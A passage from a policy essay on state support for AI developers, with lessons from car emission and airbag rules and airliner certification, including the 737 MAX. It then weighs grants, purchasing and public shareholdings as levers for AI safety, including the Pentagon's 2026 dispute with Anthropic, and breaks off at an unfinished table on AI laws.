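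Private money paid for most of the leading models. DeepSeek belongs to the founder of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 Nvidia processors before the United States restricted their sale. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding hardware, staff and earlier experiments. Moonshot raised money from private investors, chiefly Alibaba. In 2025 Alibaba announced plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. The national AI fund that Beijing set up the same year had 60 billion yuan.

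Several city governments own shares in Zhipu, whose models are among China's best, but most of that public money arrived after Zhipu had become a leading developer. As with Huawei, Chinese officials mostly backed companies that had already succeeded.

China's support for domestic chips can help its chipmakers learn, but it can also slow its AI developers and make their models worse for a time. The *Financial Times* reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek in 2025 to train its next model on Huawei's processors, but that the company went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical problems. Export controls have strengthened the case for accepting these setbacks.

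The Chinese state can take considerable credit for the universities, electricity supply and engineers that made these companies possible, but much less for choosing or financing the companies themselves. Many AI developers compete with each other, as in the electric car industry, although carmakers received far more public money.

### How the earlier instruments fit

The American military helped the chip industry by buying chips that were still too expensive for anyone else. AI developers that already have many customers do not need such a buyer. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic now earns nearly that much ($184 million) in a day. A public buyer matters more to developers that lack customers. South Korea has chosen three groups of companies to offer free AI services to everyone. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected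 for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state will lend them 512 processors and later help to pay the running costs. These services should give Korean models users and feedback, but they could also keep a weak model in use, because users who pay nothing have little reason to demand a better one.

Europe is using public purchasing to support AI computing rather than models. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), governments will act as an "anchor customer" by buying time on the gigafactories' machines. These guaranteed purchases should help the owners borrow, but they cannot ensure that anyone will train a frontier model there.

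Joint research has worked best when several firms shared a problem and could use the answer in their own products. The leading AI companies have little interest in sharing, and each can afford to do the work alone. Pooling research makes more sense for companies that are behind. Korea's developers told the government that they could compete at the frontier only if the country combined its resources. Research on neglected languages or on open data also suits a consortium, since no single company would earn much from it.

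Technology transfer needs much less help from the state in AI than it did in chips. MITI had to bargain for patents, while an AI developer can read published papers, hire a competitor's staff or start from a free open-weight model. It can also train a model on the answers of a better one (distillation). OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop competing models, but the ban is hard to enforce. Such copying makes catching up cheap and weakens the case for subsidising a leader, because foreign competitors get much of the benefit within months.

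Protection from foreign competition has probably helped Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and Chinese rules would make it difficult to do so. Local companies therefore had a huge market to themselves, though they still competed with one another. Few other countries could expect the same result. If one shut out foreign models, nearly all its businesses and laboratories would have to pay more or use worse tools, and its developers would learn from far fewer users.

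State capital can help with the very high development costs that AI shares with airliners, but an AI model may have much less time to earn them back. Suppose a new aircraft and a new AI model each cost $3 billion to develop. If the aircraft earns $300 million a year after production costs, it repays that sum in ten years and, with about twenty years on the market, has another ten in which to make a profit. If customers move to a better model after a year, the AI developer has to earn the whole $3 billion in that year, and then needs money for the next model. Launch aid for AI would therefore become a continuing subsidy unless the developer soon found customers, and the government would have to decide every year whether to stop.

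Airbus also needed public money because private investors would not wait decades for a return. Today, private investors are willing to finance AI on an enormous scale. If they became less willing, state capital would matter more, but a government would then have to ask why they had pulled out.

### A public or allied frontier project

Several groups want democracies to pool their money in a larger project. Tan and colleagues support an "Airbus for AI", a network of national organisations run as public utilities, and also cite proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

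Supporters stress the danger of depending on foreign companies. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a European Commission report that lists only American companies among the EU's five largest cloud providers and warns that they might not guarantee continuous service. Open models offer some protection because nobody can take back a downloaded model. But companies can stop publishing new ones, and Tan and colleagues cite reports that Meta, once the best-known American supplier of open models, is moving to closed ones.

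The cost would be large but affordable. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together produce more than $30 trillion of goods and services a year. Matching the $70 billion that Anthropic has to pay over the next year would cost them a little over 0.2 percent of that, a smaller share than most governments already spend on industrial policy. The United States could spend much more. Giving AI the same share of federal spending that NASA received in 1966 would come to about $300 billion a year, still less than half of what the four large technology companies are investing.

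Money alone may not be enough to produce frontier AI. Meta expects to invest $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, yet the strongest models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. France's Mistral, probably Europe's best-known AI company, has also failed to keep up with American and Chinese developers. A public project would have to hire from the same small group of experienced researchers, usually for lower pay, and let them make quick decisions that its sponsors might dislike.

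The gigafactories show how difficult this would be. The EU wants them in at least seven member states, which helps win political support but spreads out the computing power. It opened the tender in July 2026 with a deadline in November. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) later moved one part of the deadline to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The sites should open within 18 months of selection, so they will probably not be running before the second half of 2028. By comparison, the four American companies increased their quarterly investment by 84 percent in one year.

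Tan and colleagues cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope to counter the charge that public projects are slow and wasteful. These examples are weak evidence because they were chosen for their success, and none had to overtake a private competitor that was launching a better product every few months. CERN is a poor comparison because it also had no such competitor. Airbus did overtake a private competitor, but it took more than thirty years.

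Airbus also gave airlines an alternative when Boeing might otherwise have had much of the market to itself. AI already has three leading American developers and several Chinese ones not far behind, so another developer would do less to lower prices. Its main value to the sponsoring governments would be security. Governments can buy part of that security more cheaply by owning enough computing power to run open models and employing people who can adapt them. This would keep essential services running if a foreign supplier withdrew, but governments would still depend on others for the next generation of models. A frontier project is worth its much higher cost only if being some months behind in an emergency would do serious harm.

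## How cars and aircraft became safer and cleaner

Most industrial policy helps firms do something they already want to do, such as make better chips or sell more cars abroad. Carmakers had less reason to clean up exhaust, because a driver who paid for a cleaner engine would still breathe everybody else's fumes. In 1970 Phil Myers, who led the American society of automotive engineers, wrote that buyers would not pay extra for cleaner cars, so regulation had to shape the market, as Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*. The United States forced carmakers to make cleaner cars that year, and in 1993 it tried paying for research instead.

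| | Exhaust limits | Airbag rule | Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1970 | 1970 | 1993 |
| Target | 90 percent less pollution from new cars | Protection in a 30-mph crash without a seat belt | A family car that does 80 miles per gallon and costs no more |
| First deadlines | 1975 and 1976 | 1973 and 1974 | 2004, for prototypes |
| Penalty | No sales without a certificate, and up to $10,000 a car | Small fines | None |
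| Outcome | Catalysts in most new cars from 1975 | Airbags in all new cars from 1998 | Three concept cars |

### The catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 is the best-known example of a technology-forcing rule, which is a legal standard that existing technology cannot meet when lawmakers adopt it. New cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by 1975, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said industries might be asked to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

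The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) defines technology-forcing rules as covering techniques that have at least been shown to work in experiments. The catalytic converter was one such technique. It passes exhaust over a little platinum or a similar metal, which makes the hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide burn before they leave the car. But lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, and no carmaker could make petrol stations sell a different fuel. From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required unleaded petrol for new cars with converters, according to *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act*.

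A carmaker could not sell a model until the EPA had certified it, and the maximum fine for each illegal sale was more than the price of an average car. Such a severe threat was hard to carry out, so the law let the EPA suspend the limits for one year if carmakers could not meet them. The agency held hearings and made its own technical assessments to decide whether they could. It struggled to find out what was possible because a 1969 antitrust settlement barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, as Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art*. Honda helped by showing the EPA an engine that met the 1975 limits without a catalyst.

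In 1973 the EPA granted the delay but set interim limits strict enough to make most carmakers use catalysts. The share of new American cars with catalysts rose from zero in 1974 to more than 80 percent in 1975. In 1977 carmakers were about to build 1978 models that would violate the final limits, and Congress relaxed the law rather than close their factories. The hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, six years late. Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, and cars did not have to meet the original figure until 1994.

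The 1981 limits led to a catalyst that removes all three pollutants, but only if the engine mixes very close to 14.7 kilograms of air with each kilogram of petrol. Carmakers needed an oxygen sensor and a small computer to keep that ratio, so the law also sped up the adoption of computer-controlled engines. Cars on the road are now 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

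*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) used patents from 1970 to 1998 and found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated in response to emissions rules. Patents can increase for other reasons, but carmakers had little other reason to fit platinum catalysts to exhausts. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) compared regulation with public research spending more directly. It studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power-plant smoke, and found that regulation did more to induce invention.

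### Why airbags took longer

The same carmakers faced a second technology-forcing rule at almost the same time. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, consider the situation close to an ideal natural experiment. At most 30 percent of American motorists wore seat belts. In 1970 NHTSA, the new federal road safety agency, ordered carmakers to provide protection that required no action from the occupants, in the front seats by July 1973 and in all seats a year later. In practice this meant airbags. The test was to crash a car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour and measure the forces on a dummy.

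In 1972 a court ruled that NHTSA had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. Later administrations postponed, revived and then cancelled the rule. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983, and Congress later required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the difference to credibility. NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had reason to keep lobbying it, whereas the EPA needed Congress to approve a long delay. The fines for breaking safety rules were also much smaller, at most $400,000 for a whole series of violations. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation assumes the technology was ready, when carmakers and suppliers still had to develop it together. They have a point, since even the airbags of the 1990s killed almost 300 people in minor crashes, many of them children. But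 General Motors had sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, so technical problems can hardly explain the whole delay. The delay was harmful, since NHTSA estimates that airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017.

### The 80-mile-per-gallon car

In September 1993 President Clinton and the heads of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler announced the Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles. They wanted to triple the fuel economy of a family car, from 26.6 miles per gallon to about 80, without making it smaller, slower, less safe or more expensive. They planned to choose the technologies by 1997, show concept cars by 2000 and build production prototypes by 2004, but the companies did not have to sell the resulting cars. *Updating Automotive Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the government's technical head of the partnership, who thought the industry's main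 motive was "to avoid federally mandated fuel efficiency and emissions standards".

President Clinton called the partnership as ambitious as any technological venture the country had attempted, but it brought almost no new money. GAO's *Cooperative Research* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, puts federal spending at $1.25 billion from 1995 to 1999, nearly all of it on research that agencies were already funding. About 45 percent of that was only indirectly relevant or outside the partnership's control. Even counting all of it, federal spending averaged $250 million a year, equal to 1.4 percent of the $18 billion the three companies spent on research and development in 1998. Most of the federal money went to government laboratories and suppliers.

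All three concept cars arrived on time and did 70 to 80 miles per gallon. They combined small diesel engines with electric motors, an approach the partnership had chosen partly because it could be ready by the deadline. In 1999 the EPA adopted exhaust limits that such diesels might not meet. Buyers were also moving from family cars to sport utility vehicles, but the partnership never reconsidered its goal, according to *Research and Development* (Wells, 2002). Japan's Fifth Generation project had also been unable to abandon its original design. In January 2002 the Bush administration replaced the partnership with a programme for hydrogen fuel cells and dropped the 2004 prototypes.

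By then, Toyota had been selling a hybrid, the Prius, for four years. It was smaller and less efficient than the American concept cars, but people could buy one. ACCESS Magazine reports that many Japanese and European car executives saw the partnership as a threat and invested more in response. If so, the partnership helped bring hybrids to market through companies it had excluded. However, petrol was much more expensive in Japan, so Toyota had good reasons of its own to build a hybrid.

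American carmakers adopted some of the lighter materials in ordinary models. *A Vehicle for Change* (Trinkle, 2009) finds that the technical achievements were limited but that relations between the government and the industry improved.

### Is the comparison fair?

The partnership had a harder technical task, because tripling fuel economy meant redesigning the engine, body and transmission together, while a catalyst could be added to an existing car. Under the Clean Air Act, carmakers could also raise prices without losing customers to a cheaper, dirtier rival, because they all faced the same limits. The partnership's car had to attract buyers without the help of such a rule. DaimlerChrysler's version would have cost about $7,500 more than its ordinary family car, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Partnership for a New Generation of Vehicles* (2003). A family that drove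 12,000 miles a year would have saved about 285 gallons of fuel each year by switching from 26.6 to 72 miles per gallon. At $1.50 a gallon, it would have needed almost 18 years to recover the extra cost.

The partnership also probably did not prevent tighter fuel rules, although environmental groups accused carmakers of using it for that purpose. For six years from late 1995, Congress barred the transport department from raising fuel standards, and it would probably have done so without the partnership.

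The fuel rules themselves are a fairer comparison. A 1975 law required each carmaker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985. The industry average rose from about 16 to about 27 over that decade, though expensive petrol caused part of the rise. The law set looser standards for light trucks, and carmakers later sold millions of sport utility vehicles under them. Carmakers could meet the 1975 law without inventing a new kind of car, so it is weak evidence that a rule could have produced one that did 80 miles per gallon.

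Regulators can also demand more than current technology can deliver. In 1990 California required that cars with no exhaust make up 2 percent of large carmakers' sales there in 1998 and 10 percent in 2003. Only battery cars could realistically comply, but batteries were still too heavy and expensive, and in 1996 the state dropped the early targets. Electric cars sold in large numbers only after batteries had become much cheaper, with the help of large subsidies in China and elsewhere.

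### How an airliner gets its certificate

Aircraft makers have more reason to care about safety than carmakers had to care about smog, because crashes frighten their customers. Governments still do not leave it to them. In the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each new design, in these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate. The FAA identifies the rules that apply and adds special conditions for features that the rules do not cover.
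2. The two agree how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test or flight test.
3. The manufacturer produces the evidence. For example, it loads the wings to 150 percent of the greatest load expected in service, and shows that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits blocked.
4. The FAA reviews the results, its own pilots fly the aircraft, and it issues the certificate.
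5. The FAA approves the factory separately, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers.

Any failure that would destroy an aircraft must be extremely improbable, which usually means less than one chance in a billion per hour of flight. The world's large jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). If all of these jets had one fault with exactly that probability, it would cause a crash about once every thirteen years.

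After an aircraft is delivered, manufacturers and airlines must still report serious faults, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a whole fleet. Regulators decide for themselves whether to accept a foreign certificate, so China's C919 needs European approval before European airlines can fly it.

### What investigators do after a crash

Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, can take part. Investigators recover the wreckage and the flight data and cockpit voice recorders, then reconstruct what happened. They should publish a preliminary report within 30 days and try to finish within a year. Their purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. In the United States, investigators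 work for an agency that is separate from the FAA, the aviation regulator, and can criticise it. They can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them compulsory.

In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA then required large airliners to carry a device that a private company had already developed to warn pilots when they were too close to the ground. After a similar crash in Colombia in 1995, the FAA required a better version that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) finds that such crashes were 87 percent rarer in the generation of jets that introduced electronic navigation displays and terrain warnings than in the previous one.

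According to the Flight Safety Foundation, fatal accidents fell from more than 35 per million jet departures in 1959 to fewer than five by 1969. Airbus puts the rate for 2025 at 0.09. This figure excludes the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June, because investigators have not yet determined its cause. Including the crash would raise the rate to about 0.11. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller aircraft and reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025, or about 0.18 per million.

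Regulation explains only part of this improvement. Jet engines also became more reliable, and airlines trained their crews better. The newest generation of jets has about a third of the fatal accident rate of the one before, but older aircraft also fly more cargo and serve more of the world's poorer airlines. Airbus has an interest in stressing its technology because its aircraft make most of the newest generation's flights. No country has run a large airline industry without certification, so nobody can say how safe flying would have become without it. Progress also depends on prompt investigations, and IATA worries that late ones are holding back further improvement, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

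### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checks, because it has too few engineers and those employees know the aircraft best. It used to appoint them individually, but in 2009 it let Boeing choose and manage its own. Boeing's unit grew to about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of about 45 supervised it.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry after Airbus announced a more efficient A320. The MAX was the twelfth new version of a 1960s aircraft, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020) notes, so it needed only an amended certificate. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software (MCAS) that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

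Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a false activation of the software within about four seconds, but one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator in 2012. Boeing later made the software about four times as powerful without making this clear to the FAA officials who needed to know, and persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

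The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157. Regulators grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

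In its summary of its 2020 final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, the House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the report, but a panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions, including the United States, had already criticised the aircraft's certification process. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

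Delegation alone cannot explain the failure, since flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA used it. But Boeing now controlled both the information about the software and the careers of many of the people checking it. The crashes cost the company more than $20 billion, far more than any likely fine, yet the risk of such a loss did not make it careful enough. Its managers knew exactly what a delay would cost, while a crash seemed very unlikely. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about such systems and made the FAA responsible again for approving the company employees who do checks on its behalf.

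### What regulators learned from public research

Most of these rules depended on research that firms had little reason to fund. In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology who worked with the local smog agency, showed that sunlight turns car exhaust into smog. The carmakers disputed this for years. The US Air Force strapped volunteers to rocket sleds to learn how sudden a stop the human body could survive, and had the first crash dummies built to test ejection seats. Later dummies, including some that General Motors developed, let NHTSA measure safety.

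Public research has also been useful when a new rule was coming. In 1985 a downward burst of air from a storm brought down an airliner at Dallas, killing 137 people. The FAA and NASA began to study how to detect such winds, and NASA flew a Boeing 737 through storms to test instruments. In 1988 the FAA ordered airlines to install warning equipment. Manufacturers now had NASA's data and customers who were legally required to buy, and by 1994 they were selling radar that could detect such winds ahead of the plane.

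The partnership to develop an 80-mile-per-gallon car had no such customers. Governments can also easily waste money on work that firms would do anyway. Wells reports that about 40 percent of participants in another federal research programme said they would have done the same research without it.

### When rules work

Exhaust limits worked partly because the EPA could measure the result in grams per mile, without judging how an engine worked. Volkswagen still cheated by programming about 11 million diesel cars to recognise the official test and run cleanly only during it. American regulators exposed this in 2015, after university researchers measured the exhaust on real roads. The FAA had no similarly simple measure of how a startled pilot would react to unfamiliar software, so it depended on Boeing's judgement.

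A penalty also works only if officials are willing to use it. Carmakers knew in 1977 that Congress would not shut them down, and they won their delay. The interim limits of 1973 were more effective because most companies could meet them within two years. California's battery-car rule had no such intermediate step.

Regulators need to know what is feasible, but the firms that know best have reason not to tell them. In 1990 Roger Smith, the head of General Motors, unveiled an electric prototype and asked, "You guys aren't going to make us build that car, are you?" California adopted its battery-car rule later that year. A company that expects regulators to require what it demonstrates will be slower to show what it can do, unless, like Honda in the 1970s, it hopes to gain from a rule that its larger competitors will find harder to meet.

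## Whether funding can make frontier AI developers put safety first

Developers of frontier AI mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, and a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A government that wants developers to take more care can pass a law, as governments have for cars and aircraft, or it can use money. It can fund safety research, attach safety conditions to grants, computing power or building sites, write safety terms into its purchasing contracts, or buy shares in a developer and vote on what the company does.

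### The price of a month's delay

A developer will accept safety conditions only if the support is worth more to it than compliance and delay would cost:

S > C + m × d × R

where S is the value of the support, C is the cost of complying (extra tests and outside inspectors, for example), m is the number of months by which the conditions delay a model, R is the developer's monthly revenue, and d is the share of a month's revenue that it loses for each month of delay.

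Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $5.7 billion a month. If a month's delay costs a tenth of a month's revenue, the support has to exceed about $0.57 billion plus the cost of compliance. The tenth is only an assumption. A developer whose current model is still the best on the market might lose almost nothing by waiting. If a competitor launched a better model in the meantime, the loss could be a third of a month's revenue, or $1.9 billion, and some customers might never return.

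Most public payments to AI developers are small by this measure. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years, would cover about eleven days' delay. Delay also costs more as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in one quarter, so on the same assumption a month's delay would have cost $390 million three months earlier.

Developers that need the money are the most willing to accept conditions, but they are usually behind. The leaders have the least reason to take the money, though their models are likely to pose the newest risks. A government could therefore pay followers to be careful, or help them catch up, while the leaders carry on as before. It could also pay for precautions that a company would have taken anyway, as happened with many participants in the federal research programme that Wells described.

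### Conditions on grants, computing power and sites

Governments can enforce conditions when they pay in stages, as the US Department of Energy did with Fisker. South Korea enforced a condition when it dropped Naver Cloud from its AI contest, but that condition concerned where the technology came from rather than safety. No government appears to have made a leading developer delay a model or build it differently by attaching a safety condition to a grant.

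Land and electricity may give governments more leverage than cash, because developers are short of places to put data centres. If a federal site lets a developer open a data centre six months sooner, and the centre earns $200 million a month after running costs, the site is worth $1.2 billion to the developer. That is enough to cover two months' delay in the example above.

The United States briefly tried attaching safety conditions to its support for AI developers. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres, on terms that included evaluating the national-security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, before any company had built a data centre under it. The Trump administration also dropped most of the conditions on Intel's grant when it took shares in the company.

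A government loses leverage once the data centre is running, even if it does not change its mind. Closing the data centre would eliminate jobs and might interrupt services that the government uses, so the developer has reason to doubt a threat to close it, much as carmakers did in 1977. Conditions are most useful when officials can check that the developer has met them before handing over the money or the land.

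### What government buyers can demand

Purchasing terms have changed what developers do, at least on security. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for a security clearance before it could support classified work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its Claude models also met the government's highest cloud security standards for unclassified data. But protection against spies and hackers is only part of AI safety, and in other ways the government got a less restricted product. Anthropic can detect harmful use of its commercial models and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security work, monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

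The federal government's purchasing terms also change with the administration. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to write risk management into their AI contracts. The Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025, and in July it ordered agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025 under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

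On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

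The contract was too small to buy Anthropic's consent. It was worth at most $25 million a quarter, while growth rates reported by Fortune imply that Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic told a court that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That threat was far larger than the contract, but Anthropic still did not give way.

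Two courts have disagreed about whether the government's actions against Anthropic were legal. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

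Both rulings stand for now because the two designations rest on different laws, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argued that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November.

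The Pentagon had a reasonable point that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces fight. But the dispute shows a risk of using public purchasing to promote safety, because the government used its position as a customer to remove limits that the developer considered safety measures. Another administration could use the same power to require such limits, and the next could forbid them again. Even while Anthropic's terms were in force, they offered weak protection because the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

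### Proposals for federal stakes in AI developers

A shareholder can influence a company for as long as it keeps its shares, so ownership might give more lasting influence than a contract. In June 2026 Trump confirmed that officials were discussing whether the American public should own part of the leading AI companies. Deutscher reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) that White House officials had by then been talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the idea for more than a year.

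In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values that stake at $42.6 billion and notes that the plan may need an act of Congress. OpenAI wanted other developers to do the same, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic and the administration had never discussed such a stake.

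Most of this debate was about sharing profits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into "Trump Accounts", the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national investment fund (Mueller 2026, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*). Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman's motive might be to befriend Trump or win government contracts. The reported offer came days after Washington delayed one of OpenAI's models, so the government could evidently influence releases without owning shares.

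Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill meant to change what the largest AI companies do. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on them, payable in shares, and put the shares into a public fund. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Sanders also wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that he wanted the government to have as many seats on each company's board as the other shareholders.

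Free-market groups opposed both kinds of plan. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, calls equity stakes "soft" nationalisation and warns that officials would decide which firms and technical solutions deserve support. The institute would prefer broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

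By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced a deal, and Congress had not passed Sanders's bill. Even if OpenAI hands over a 5 percent stake, the government will gain little direct control, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, and a similar promise to OpenAI would leave the government with even less influence.

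### Would the government go easy on a company it owned?

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) says the same interest could affect decisions on whether to limit a model's release. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express (*Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*) that the government would become "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off". NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* adds that part-ownership could make a federal bailout more likely, which would be another instance of the soft budget constraint.

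A small stake gives the government only a weak financial reason to be lenient with a developer. If blocking a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on its 5 percent stake, which is less than a thousandth of what it spends in a year. The 21 percent corporate tax already gives it a larger interest in OpenAI's future profits.

Sanders's plan would create a much stronger conflict of interest. If the companies lost 10 percent of their value, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,000 for every American. His office says the fund could pay each American $1,000 a year, so voters would notice if safety rules reduced the payment. The plan would give the government far more power to stop a release, but using that power could greatly reduce the value of the fund.

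Some evidence suggests that American regulators treat public bodies more leniently than private ones. In 2016 the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities. The public ones broke environmental laws more often, yet regulators were less likely to penalise them. But these bodies were wholly public, and local taxpayers or customers would have paid any fine.

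General Motors is a closer comparison, since the US government owned a large part of it between 2009 and 2013. The road safety agency, NHTSA, considered investigating the company's faulty ignition switches in 2007 and 2010, but decided against it both times. General Motors later linked the fault to 124 deaths. Government ownership probably does not explain the 2010 mistake, since the agency had made the same one in 2007, before the government owned any shares. The worry seems justified for a majority stake, or where one official both runs and supervises a company, as Habibie did in Indonesia. It is much weaker for a small non-voting stake, but such a stake would also do very little for safety.

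A golden share might avoid the financial conflict, because it can give a government a veto without a share of the profits. The United States has one in U.S. Steel that covers plant closures, and Japan has one in Rapidus. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government stop the release of any model that failed an agreed test, though whether it did so would still depend on who was in office.

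### What the law compels

Four laws now apply to frontier developers or soon will:

| Law | What it compels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
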